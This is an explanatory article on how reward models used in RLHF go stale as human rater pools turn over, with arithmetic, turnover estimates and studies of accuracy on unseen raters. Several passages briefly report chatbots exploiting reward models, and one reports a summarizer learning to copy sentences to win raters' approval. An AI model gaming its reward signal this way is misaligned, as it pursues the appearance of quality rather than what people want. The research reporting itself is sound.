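# How reward models go out of date when their human raters change

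## How a reward model learns from raters, and how it goes out of date

A reward model is a machine learning model that scores an AI system's answers by how much people would prefer them. It learns from comparisons in which a rater, a person whose judgments train or test the model, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. After training on many thousands of these choices, the reward model can score answers that no rater has read. Developers then use the scores to train a chatbot or to select among its answers. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is one of the main ways to turn a language model, which at first only continues text, into a usable assistant.

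A reward model can stay in use long after the raters made their choices. In the meantime, some raters leave, new ones arrive, and the company may rewrite its instructions or replace the officials who set the standard. There is little direct evidence on how fast the model goes out of date or whether a few new judgments can repair it. One reason is that developers rarely publish the data. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

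### From comparisons to scores

Most developers buy comparisons from a data vendor. The two companies first agree on written instructions for the raters, which can be long and cover many corner cases. According to Lambert, the vendor then delivers the comparisons in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers usually keep only which answer won. The winning answer may still be a poor one, because raters only judge it against the alternative on the screen.

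The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. *Llama 2* (2023), a report on an early family of Meta chatbots, describes replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Meta trained on more than 1.4 million of its own comparisons, plus public datasets.

A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the scores to the raters' choices. If the first answer has score r₁ and the second has score r₂, then

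P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Suppose the scores are 2 and 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks the first answer. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%.

Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores the first answer 2 and the second 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked the first and 1.31 if the rater picked the second. If 70 out of 100 raters pick the first answer, the average penalty is lowest when the scores differ by 0.85, which gives the first answer a predicted probability of 70%.

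Developers then use the scores to train the chatbot. In one method, the chatbot generates several answers to each prompt, and the developers train it on the one the reward model scores highest. In another, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot step by step to raise its scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. Meta used the first method alone for the early versions of Llama 2's chatbot and later combined the two. No person judges the individual answers at this stage, so the chatbot can learn the reward model's mistakes.

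### One score for everyone

The formula has no term for who made a judgment or when. Developers could add such information, but most pipelines still train a single reward model on pooled data, as *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) points out. For each pair of answers, the target of this training is exactly the plain average of the individual raters' probabilities of preferring the first to the second (*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, 2026).

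If raters pick the first answer 70% of the time, every rater may lean mildly toward it and pick it seven times out of ten, or seven raters in ten may always pick it while the other three never do. The fitted score difference is 0.85 in both cases. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between scores. A firm split between two camps therefore looks the same as a pool of people who find the choice close. Collecting more comparisons of two answers does not help much, because a result reviewed in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) shows that such comparisons cannot by themselves reveal which types of rater are in the pool. Identifying those types would require raters to rank three or more answers.

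*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the date, or the criterion the rater was applying. The paper proves that, with unlimited data covering all pairs equally, the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives across the whole pool.

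One example is a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather read about something other than Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. With a different mix of customers, the same formula would produce a different chatbot. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes more generally that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference" and that the result depends on whom the developer sampled. For the same reason, the result also depends on when the developer sampled them. Some versions of the Bradley-Terry model let scores change over time, but an ordinary reward model treats a disagreement between last year's raters and this year's as more noise.

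### What counts as going out of date

The obvious test is to run an old reward model on new judgments and see whether its accuracy falls. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the rater picked the answer that the model scored higher.

A reward model's accuracy can fall because new comparisons are harder, even if the same raters apply the same standards, so a fall alone isn't enough to show that the model is out of date. Meta's helpfulness model for Llama 2 agreed with the raters' choice 80.7% of the time when they called one answer significantly better, and 54.7% of the time when they called the difference negligible or were unsure. As the chatbot improved, its answers became more alike, and later batches held more of these near-ties.

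Disagreement among raters has a similar effect. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) had three raters judge each pair in a set. Training raised a reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to about 71% on the pairs where all three agreed. Measured against labels from one randomly chosen rater, the same training raised accuracy from 59.0% to at most 60.2%. Any model, even a new one, will look worse when tested on labels from a more divided pool of raters.

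Staleness is the difference in accuracy between an old reward model and the same model trained on fresh judgments, when both are tested on the current raters' judgments. In *Time Waits for No One!*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) used this design for eight language tasks. They fixed the test period, varied the period of the training data and kept the training sets the same size, so that harder test questions would not be mistaken for decay. Over five years, models that guessed a US politician's party from a tweet lost as much as 40 points on a 100-point accuracy measure, while models that predicted the star rating of a Yelp review lost about one. There is no reason to expect all reward models to go out of date at the same rate either.

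Nie and colleagues made the closest published measurement for reward models. They trained a series of models, each on all the data up to a given batch, and tested every model on every batch. The figures below are for judgments of finished conversations from late 2024.

| Test batch | September model | Model trained through that batch | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | 72.5% | 72.5% | 0 |
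| October 18 | 57.2% | 72.1% | 14.9 |
| November 18 | 55.8% | 72.5% | 16.7 |
| December 29 | 57.5% | 74.2% | 16.7 |

On judgments that raters made while chatting with a character themselves, the September model's accuracy fell from 60.8% on its own batch to 50.3% on October's, about the level of chance. A fresh model reached 64.4% on the October batch, 14.1 points above the September model, so the September model's 10.5-point drop understated the problem.

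These losses are large for 25 days, but they are probably weak evidence about the effect of changing raters. The gap hardly grew after October, whereas slow turnover should have kept widening it. The December model also predicted the September judgments slightly better than the September model had (74.2% against 72.5%). A single set of scores cannot fit opposite verdicts on the same pair, so the old and new judgments seem to have been largely compatible, unless the model could tell from the text which period a judgment came from. Meta had also kept its instructions nearly constant. The most likely explanation is that each batch brought new conversations and new kinds of answers. But the experiment did not hold the raters fixed, so turnover may have contributed.

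### Four kinds of change

At least four things can come between an old reward model and the judgments it has to predict.

A rater pool can change through turnover, when some raters leave and others with different preferences replace them. The pool can shift in the same way without anyone leaving if some raters start contributing more judgments than before. Raters can also change individually, so that the same people judge differently than they used to. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines this within-rater change.

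New written instructions can reverse a rater's judgment without changing the rater's own taste. After one version of Meta's characters overused emojis, the company adjusted its rater guidelines and its data mix, and later versions used fewer. A conscientious rater might well have approved an emoji-filled answer before the guidelines changed and marked it down afterward.

Finally, the AI changes. Training against the reward model pushes the chatbot toward answers unlike the ones raters compared, so the reward model has to score a kind of text that was missing from its training data. The *Llama 2* paper warns that the reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" for this reason.

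This last change alters the questions, while the other three alter the verdicts on questions that stay the same. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) offers a general method for dividing a loss of performance between these two kinds of change. It compares the old and new periods on the kinds of cases that occur in both. Any difference on these shared cases comes from changed verdicts, and the rest of the loss comes from the change in cases. Political scientists face the same problem when they use votes on bills that differ every year to estimate a legislator's ideal point, the position on a scale that the legislator likes best.

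For reward models, a developer could isolate each change with a fairly simple experiment:

| Change | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Turnover | Departing and arriving raters judge the same pairs under the same instructions |
| Within-rater change | The same raters judge the same pairs again after some months |
| New instructions | Randomly assigned halves of one pool judge the same pairs under the old and new text |
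| New kinds of answers | The same raters judge pairs from the old and new chatbot in the same week |

Developers usually handle new kinds of answers by retraining in rounds. They collect comparisons of the chatbot's latest answers, retrain the reward model, train the chatbot again and repeat. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used an early version of this method, retraining the reward model 19 times during a single training run. Fresh data helped with summarizing text but not with simpler style tasks. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) proposed the approach under the name "iterated online RLHF" and mixed each round's comparisons with all the earlier ones.

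Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well this works. Over four rounds, the reward models became harder for the chatbot to exploit. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little exploitation remained at the end. Training on the comparisons from every round worked far better than training on only those from the latest.

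That last finding may not carry over to a changing pool of raters. Wolf and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human raters, and its standards stayed fixed, so old comparisons were as valid as new ones. When the raters have changed, keeping all the comparisons also keeps the preferences of people who have left. Retraining in rounds adds judgments from the current raters, but only as a side effect, and the old data can outweigh them.

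### Separating who judges from how they judge

Some arithmetic shows how turnover alone can move a pool. Divide the raters into two groups. The pool's preference is each group's share of the judgments times that group's preference, added together:

pool preference = (A's share × A's preference) + (B's share × B's preference)

Suppose group A prefers a cautious answer to a bolder one 80% of the time, and group B does 40% of the time. If A supplies 75% of the judgments, 70% of all judgments favor the cautious answer (0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40). If A's share then falls to 25%, that figure drops to 50% through a composition effect, even though nobody has changed their mind.

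If group B's preference for caution also rises over the same period, from 40% to 50%, the new average is 57.5%, a total fall of 12.5 points. We can divide the fall between the two causes by multiplying each change in share by the group's average preference over the two periods, and each change in preference by the group's average share. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa introduced this kind of decomposition in 1955.

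- Composition effect: (−0.50 × 80) + (0.50 × 45) = −17.5 points
- Within-rater change: 0.50 × 10 = +5 points

The averages are a convention. B's change of mind would count for 2.5 points at its original share of 25%, and 7.5 points at its later share of 75%. Using the average avoids favoring either period.

The choice of groups matters more. If the people who joined group B were more cautious than its earlier members, the calculation would count their arrival as a change of mind. Finer groups reduce this error, and the finest possible group is a single rater. But a rater who appears in only one period has no judgments from another period to compare, so measuring within-rater change properly requires repeated judgments from people who stayed.

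A shift in the pool's preference also does not always make a reward model stale. In the example, a reward model from the first period ranks the cautious answer higher and is right 70% of the time. After the pool moves to 57.5%, the old model is right 57.5% of the time, but so is a fresh one, since both still rank the cautious answer first. The old model's accuracy has fallen by 12.5 points, but its staleness on this pair is zero. If group A had instead left entirely and B had stayed at 40%, the old model would be right 40% of the time and a fresh one 60%, a staleness of 20 points. Staleness in this sense builds up only on pairs where the majority has flipped. The old scores can still do harm before then, because training a chatbot depends on the size of the score difference as well as its direction. At 57.5%, a fresh model would put the cautious answer ahead by 0.30, while the old one would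 still put it ahead by 0.85.

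## How fast pools of paid raters turn over

The size of a composition effect depends on how many raters leave and who replaces them, but AI developers publish very little about either. The best long-run measurement comes from a more established workforce on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small paid tasks such as labeling images and answering surveys. Even that measurement is an estimate, because Amazon does not disclose how many workers are available at any moment (Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues, 2021, *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research*).

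### Measuring departures on Mechanical Turk

For *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (2018), Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis posted a short survey every 15 minutes from March 2015 to July 2017. Workers earned five cents per response and could respond at most once every 30 days. The researchers collected 84,511 responses from 39,461 people.

They then used capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. Ecologists catch some animals, mark them, release them and later catch a second group. If a fifth of the second group carry marks, the marked animals probably make up about a fifth of the whole population. On Mechanical Turk, answering the survey counted as a capture. In April 2015, 2,812 workers answered. In June there were 2,828 responses, 593 of them from workers who had also answered in April. The marked share was therefore 21%, which implies a population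 of

2,812 × 2,828 / 593 ≈ 13,410

This calculation assumes that nobody leaves between the two samples. When Difallah and colleagues repeated it for 100,000 random pairs of 30-day periods, the estimate rose with the time between the samples, which suggests that marked workers were leaving. If half of them leave and newcomers replace them, the overlap halves and the estimate doubles, even though the population has not grown. The departure rate can therefore be calculated from the rise in the estimate.

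To do so, the paper assumes that every worker has the same constant chance of leaving on any given day. The share of workers still present after t days is then

S(t) = e^(−λt)

where λ is the daily departure rate. The best fit was a half-life of 404 days, meaning that half of the workers leave within that time. It corresponds to about one worker in 580 leaving each day. The paper's abstract gives a wider range of 12 to 18 months. New arrivals roughly balanced the departures, so the total stayed fairly stable while the members changed.

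With a half-life of h months, the share of workers gone after t months is 1 − 2^(−t/h):

| Time since the judgments | Gone, 12-month half-life | Gone, 404-day half-life | Gone, 18-month half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 29% | 27% | 21% |
| 1 year | 50% | 47% | 37% |
| 2 years | 75% | 71% | 60% |

At these rates, most raters would stay through the roughly six weeks that a vendor typically spends collecting comparisons, but 37% to 50% would be gone a year later.

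The same arithmetic can be applied to Meta's experiment with AI characters, in which a reward model fell 14.9 points behind a fresh one in 25 days. At Mechanical Turk's 404-day half-life, only about 4% of raters would leave in that time. Even if every replacement reversed the choices of the person who left, the gap would be at most about 8 points, assuming that all raters contributed equally. Turnover at that pace could not have caused all of the loss, although Meta's own raters may have left faster.

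The half-life is only approximate. Someone who got tired of a five-cent survey looks the same in this data as someone who left the platform, so workers may have left more slowly than the half-life implies. The estimate also assumes a constant departure rate, though Difallah and colleagues found no significant variation when they let the rate change over time. A more flexible model with three groups of workers gave a similar survival rate, but its results depended on the number of groups they chose.

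### Why the head count misleads

A pool can lose half of its workers and still keep the people who made most of the judgments. Jain, Das Sarma and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics*, analyzed 27 million tasks on a large commercial marketplace, which they had agreed not to name. Just 10% of the workers did more than 80% of the tasks. The 52.7% of workers who were active on only one day together did 2.4% of the tasks.

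Suppose that 1,000 raters work on a project and 100 of them make 80% of the judgments. Each of these heavy contributors makes, on average, as many judgments as 36 of the others. Losing 50 heavy contributors would therefore remove 5% of the raters and 40% of the judgments, while losing 450 light contributors would remove 45% of the raters but only 10% of the judgments.

Concentration also makes a pool more sensitive to chance. When newcomers come from the same population as the people they replace, individual differences mostly cancel out in a large and evenly active pool. They cancel out less in this example, where the average is about as variable as that of 155 equally active raters. On a question where 70% of people always pick one answer and 30% always pick the other, replacing every rater with someone drawn at random from the same population would typically move the pool's preference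 by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 2 if all 1,000 raters contributed equally. Movements of this size would flip the majority only on fairly close questions.

It therefore matters a lot whether the heavy contributors stay. In the marketplace that Jain and colleagues studied, 79% of workers had less than 100 days between their first and last task. If workers left at a constant rate with a half-life of 404 days, only 16% would leave that soon. But some workers were active on more than 350 days, even though the regular data covered only about 18 months. It seems that many people try this kind of work and quickly stop, while a small group stays and does most of it.

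The Mechanical Turk half-life probably describes the small group of frequent participants better than it describes the average person who signs up. A worker who is ten times as likely as another to answer in any given month is about a hundred times as likely to appear in both of two samples. Frequent participants therefore make up most of the overlap from which Difallah and colleagues calculated the departure rate. This makes the estimate more useful for reward models, because frequent participants would also supply most of the judgments.

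A pool's makeup can also depend on the time of day. About 90% of the Mechanical Turk workers who answered the survey at midnight UTC were in the United States, compared with about 45% at 10 a.m. UTC. A developer who posted two batches of comparisons ten hours apart could have reached different pools. The mix also changed sharply around May 2016, when the US share dropped and more workers from Canada, Britain and elsewhere joined. Difallah and colleagues attribute this to Amazon reversing a 2012 policy that restricted enrollment from abroad. The international share then drifted back toward its earlier level.

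### xAI replaces its generalists

A company can also change much of its pool within days. xAI trains its Grok chatbot with the help of annotators, whom it calls AI tutors, who rate Grok's responses and label content. On September 12, 2025, the company laid off at least 500 of them, about a third of the team. Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month* reported that membership of the company's internal chat service fell from more than 1,500 to around 1,000 that day. By September 16, after more than 100 further cuts, it was around 900. A pool with Mechanical Turk's half-life would take about eight months to lose a third of its workers.

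xAI mainly cut generalists, who moved between projects that included reviewing video and refining Grok's personality. An email quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* called this a "strategic pivot," and xAI announced that it would immediately expand its team of specialists tenfold. The advertised pay rose as well, from $35–65 an hour for earlier annotator roles to $45–100 for the new ones.

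Just before the layoffs, xAI told workers to take tests that would help determine their future roles. Most covered subjects such as science and coding, but one, for "Shitposters and Doomscrollers," asked workers to rank social media posts from "Weak" to "Banger." It is unclear how much the scores affected who stayed. If they did, xAI was partly choosing its raters by taste, which would shift the pool's preferences more directly than ordinary turnover does.

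The expansion is harder to trace than the cuts. Diego Pasini, then the team's new head, told staff that the team would grow tenfold, to roughly 10,000 people. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported on June 3 that xAI had been recruiting accountants, finance experts, scientists and comedians early that year but had now paused this hiring. *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* (Bhowmik, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the human resources department could not keep up with the applicants and that the pause was not expected to be permanent. xAI had also laid off more people in early March, including some outside the training teams.

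Less than a week later, xAI put Jack Garabedian, an engineer from the satellite internet service Starlink, in charge of the team. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) described the team as including "hundreds of experts," so it probably never came close to 10,000 people. The specialist group may still have grown tenfold if it started small.

The leadership changes may matter as much as the layoffs, because each manager could have changed what raters were told to reward. Pasini had taken over after the previous manager lost access to company systems in September 2025, so three people ran the team within about nine months. It is also unclear whether xAI kept using the judgments of the generalists it had dismissed.

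### Changes among contractors

Most of xAI's competitors rely on contractors from outside firms, so a developer's pool can change when a project ends or the developer switches supplier. In November 2025 Mercor, a startup that supplies such contractors, ended a large Meta project called Musen and cut thousands of people, according to Business Insider. Futurism's *Short Changed* puts the project's peak at about 5,000 workers. Mercor soon offered contractors similar work at lower pay, so some of the same people may have kept rating answers. Those who accepted could still differ from those who refused, for instance in how much they depended on the income.

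Developers also change suppliers for reasons unrelated to the quality of the raters' judgments. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google planned to stop using Scale AI, a large data-labeling company, after Meta invested in it. Rival labs feared that information about their strategy and technology would leak. Such a change could replace most of a pool at once, unless the raters also moved to the new supplier.

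Sama, a labeling company that once worked for Meta and OpenAI, is liquidating, Perrigo (2026) reported in November in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. This probably has little effect on the two companies' current pools, since Sama no longer worked for them. But the liquidation makes it harder to find Sama's raters again and have them judge the same pairs as their successors. Amazon's Mechanical Turk is closing too. Krista Pawloski, who started working on the platform in 2008, wrote about its closure in October 2026 in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*.

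The Mechanical Turk figures are therefore historical, and there is no modern equivalent, though news reports give some idea of the size of today's workforce. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) refers to agencies that manage more than 10,000. Several of these contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. If raters let a chatbot choose the better answer, an update to that chatbot could change their judgments even though the raters stay the same.

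Even good employment figures would miss some turnover, because raters can change projects without leaving their contractor. A Guardian article reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) describes a rater who joined the contractor GlobalLogic in spring 2024. Her work included choosing which of two responses better fit the guidelines. By September 2025 she had worked on five projects, including Google's Gemini chatbot and its AI search summaries. If she did them one at a time, she averaged three or four months on each. GlobalLogic's employment figures would not show these moves, even though each project would have gained and lost a rater.

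To estimate rater turnover for a particular reward model, outsiders would need to know how many raters judged its comparisons, how unevenly they shared the work and how many returned for the next round. Developers do not usually publish this information. A developer that records a rater's identification number with each judgment could get it by counting, without using capture-recapture.

Even with those counts, we would not know whether the newcomers judge differently. Difallah and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers about their gender, year of birth, marital status, household size, income and location, but not about their preferences. At xAI, a banker might well prefer a different answer about bonds than a generalist would, yet the two might agree about which of Grok's jokes is funnier. The public record shows at most that some paid raters left and others took over their work.

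## How much accuracy a reward model loses on raters it has not seen

Researchers can leave some raters' judgments out of a reward model's training data, then test the model on those judgments to find out whether new raters judge differently from the people they replace.

### OpenAI's test on unseen raters

The best-known test of this kind is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors worked on the project. The researchers split the raters into five groups with about the same amount of data each. They trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been the unseen one. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the unseen raters' choices, compared with 72.4% for raters whose data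 they were trained on.

An appendix reverses the two figures, which would mean that the models were more accurate on raters they had not seen than on the raters they were trained on. The main text describes the result as "a small decrease," so the appendix is probably wrong.

Because every group took a turn, the 2.8-point difference cannot come from one group being harder to predict than the rest. It is a rough estimate of how much accuracy the model would lose if similar people replaced every rater at once. If only some raters were replaced, the loss would be proportionally smaller. At Mechanical Turk's 404-day half-life, 47% of raters would leave within a year, which would lower accuracy by about 1.3 points if everyone contributed equally.

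This was a favorable case, though. OpenAI had hired all five groups through the same two companies and given them the same screening test. It preferred candidates who agreed with its researchers about which answers were better and which text was sensitive, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each. The raters it chose were probably more alike than the people who applied. The unseen raters also worked on the same project as the others, with the same instructions and a shared chat room for questions.

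OpenAI hired more raters without screening them, and they preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the original raters did. But this was an easy test. The original raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers 85% of the time, and people with quite different tastes could agree on a difference that clear. A reward model mostly has to rank answers that are much closer in quality.

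A current reward model may also lose more accuracy on new raters than the 2022 model did, if it has captured more of its original raters' preferences. The 2022 model's accuracy on familiar raters was about the same as the rate at which two of those raters agreed with each other, 72.6%. A reward model can be more accurate than that. If 84% of raters prefer the same answer on every pair, two randomly chosen raters agree only 73% of the time, but a model that always picks the majority's answer matches a randomly chosen rater 84% of the time.

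### Raters with a different standard

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an earlier OpenAI paper, found that hired raters often disagreed with the researchers, even though the researchers had given them written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. Raters chose the best of four texts, so random guessing would produce 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired raters only 38% of the time when choosing the most positive continuation of a story, and 46% of the time when choosing the best summary of a Reddit post.

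Careless answers also reduce agreement, so low agreement does not prove that the two groups had different standards. But at least some raters seem to have had their own standard. The paper suggests that they checked whether a summary copied sentences from the original, which was a quick way to make sure it was accurate. The trained model learned to copy whole sentences, and the raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones. More judgments from the same raters would not have exposed the problem. But if the authors had taken over the judging, a reward model trained on the hired raters' choices could have lost far more than 2.8 points.

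### Swapping one rater for another

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, ran an experiment close to the ideal turnover test, but with single raters instead of pools. Two PhD researchers and three AI models each rated the same 2,000 research ideas, with five ideas for each of 400 requests. The team trained a separate reward model on each rater's judgments, then tested every reward model against all five raters on 80 requests held out of training. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly.

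| Tested on | Trained on GPT-5.6 Terra | Trained on Gemini 3.7 Flash | Trained on Claude Haiku 4.5 | Trained on PhD 1 | Trained on PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.4 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 67.3 | 59.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83.6 | 91.9 | 91.3 | 71.1 | 60.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.7 | 90.7 | 91.7 | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| PhD 1 | 67.1 | 60.5 | 54.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| PhD 2 | 62.0 | 53.0 | 45.8 | 74.6 | 80.0 |

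Swapping the two PhD researchers' reward models lowered accuracy by 1.9 points for one researcher and 5.3 points for the other. Gu and colleagues calculated margins of error of about 3 points for two of the differences between AI raters. If the comparisons between the PhD researchers are about as precise, the 1.9-point loss could be due to chance, but the 5.3-point loss probably is not.

Switching from AI raters to human ones reduced accuracy much more. The reward model trained on Haiku's ratings ranked only 45.8% of PhD 2's pairs correctly, slightly worse than chance. Some of this gap may come from the study's design. The AI raters gave seven detailed scores per idea, while the PhD researchers gave one overall rating, and only the reward models trained on AI ratings received a review of the relevant literature. Even so, the result suggests that if contractors secretly let a chatbot choose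 the better answer, a reward model trained on those choices may predict people's preferences poorly.

The loss also depends on the direction of the change. A model trained on Terra's ratings fell about 8 points short on Gemini's, while one trained on Gemini's fell only about 1 point short on Terra's. This is probably because Terra's ratings are harder to predict, so a reward model learns less from them, even about preferences the two AI raters share. Similarly, if careful human raters replace careless ones, the old reward model could fall behind a new one partly because its training data was poor, even if both groups want the same things.

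### Countries, age groups and experts

We might expect a reward model to lose more accuracy when the new raters come from a different country. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries talked to chatbots and scored the answers. The researchers started with a general reward model and trained a separate copy on raters from each of seven countries. They then tested each copy on new raters from the same country.

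The general model was right 58.6% of the time on average, and the national versions 62.1%. The gap of 3.6 points is only slightly larger than OpenAI's, but it varied a lot by country. Training on local raters raised accuracy by 9.3 points in Mexico and 0.3 points in Australia, but lowered it by 2.3 points in South Africa.

Nationality may explain only part of these gains. The extra training also exposed the model to PRISM's conversations and chatbots, which could have helped regardless of the raters' country. To separate the two effects, researchers could train a model on the same number of PRISM judgments from another country and see how much of the gain remained.

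*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) describes a more direct test, although it used judgments of offensiveness rather than preferences between answers. The researchers trained a language model on D3CODE, an international collection of such judgments, but left out certain groups, including Brazilians and people aged 50 or over. The model still worked on the missing groups, but it was less well calibrated, meaning that its numerical predictions matched their judgments less closely. A reward model with this problem could keep its accuracy and still give a chatbot misleading scores during training.

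A reward model can predict a group's judgments poorly even when its training data includes that group. According to *PAFO* (2026), a reward model trained on everyone's judgments tends to learn the majority group's preferences. If rater turnover later makes the minority the majority, the model may predict the new majority's judgments poorly, even though it was trained on similar people.

The largest gaps in accuracy appear when the raters are experts. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked thousands of scientists to rate hypotheses that AI had generated from their own recent papers. Given two hypotheses, the best general reward model correctly predicted which one a scientist would call more novel 49% of the time, more feasible 53% of the time, and more likely to be true 55% of the time. Models trained on the ratings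 of biologists or social scientists were right 62% to 69% of the time.

These gaps of 9 to 20 points overstate the effect of changing raters, because the question changed too. General reward models learn which chatbot answer people would prefer, and people don't necessarily prefer a more novel hypothesis.

Bao and colleagues also compared models trained on a single field with one trained on all four fields in the study. The biology model predicted biologists' ratings better than the four-field model did, by 3 to 5.5 points. In chemistry, which supplied only 3% of the papers, the single-field model did worse than the four-field model on every measure, by as much as 11.6 points. After a developer's raters change, a model trained on both former and new raters may likewise predict the new raters better than one trained on them alone, until they have supplied enough judgments.

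### Removing raters also changes the pool

A developer can change its rater pool by discarding judgments from raters who seem unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

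The data came from PluriHarms, in which 100 raters scored how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority verdict, with 50 points as the threshold for harm. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% could refer to the 17 flips alone if the analysis covered about 91 requests, or to the combined count of 28 if it covered about 150. In the second case, removing the less consistent raters flipped only about 11% of verdicts. Some flips could also be chance, because a sample of five can easily change the result on a close case.

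The 13 points are the difference between the two halves' average ratings. Removing one half moves the pool's average by half as much, or about 6.6 points.

The more consistent raters were also stricter, so removing the less consistent ones made the pool stricter. This shift comes from changing who is in the pool, even if the developer thinks of it as cleaning the data. It would be hard to predict from the raters' demographic and psychological traits, which explained very little of the inconsistency.

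Whether the removed raters were unreliable is also debatable. The measure of inconsistency compared how much a rater's scores varied within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of requests. It did not rely on asking people the same question twice. A rater who gave every privacy question the same score could therefore look more reliable than one who carefully separated harmless questions from dangerous ones.

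A flipped harm label does not necessarily mean a reward model is out of date. If strict raters add 13 points to every request's score, many scores will cross the threshold, but the requests will stay in the same order, so a reward model trained on comparisons could remain just as accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open how filtering would affect a reward model's performance.

### How many judgments it takes to notice

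Even a real loss can be expensive to detect. Suppose that a developer measures an old reward model's accuracy on one sample of judgments from former raters and another from current ones. To tell OpenAI's 72.4% from 69.6%, each sample needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.724 × 0.276 + 0.696 × 0.304) / 0.028² ≈ 4,100 judgments

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the loss, so detecting a loss of 1.4 points, about what a year of Mechanical Turk turnover might cause, would take about 16,000 judgments in each sample.

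It is much more efficient to train a fresh model on some of the current raters' judgments and score both models on the same new pairs, which also rules out harder questions as the cause of the gap. When the two models choose the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so the pair cannot show which is better. Only their disagreements matter. If s is the share of pairs on which they disagree, detecting a gap of 2.8 points takes about

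(1.96 + 0.84)² × s / 0.028² ≈ 10,000 × s pairs

The developer can find the disagreements by running both models, before paying any raters. The raters then only need to judge those pairs.

| Share of pairs on which the models disagree | Pairs to run through both models | Pairs for raters to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 400 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 900 |

In the first row, a 2.8-point advantage means that the raters side with the fresh model about 64 times out of 100.

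Training the fresh model now takes the most resources. It needs about as much training data as the old model had. With less, it could perform poorly and hide how out of date the old model is. OpenAI's raters ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model. Two models can also disagree because their training began from different random starting points, so it helps to train several of each. OpenAI used three starting points in its test.

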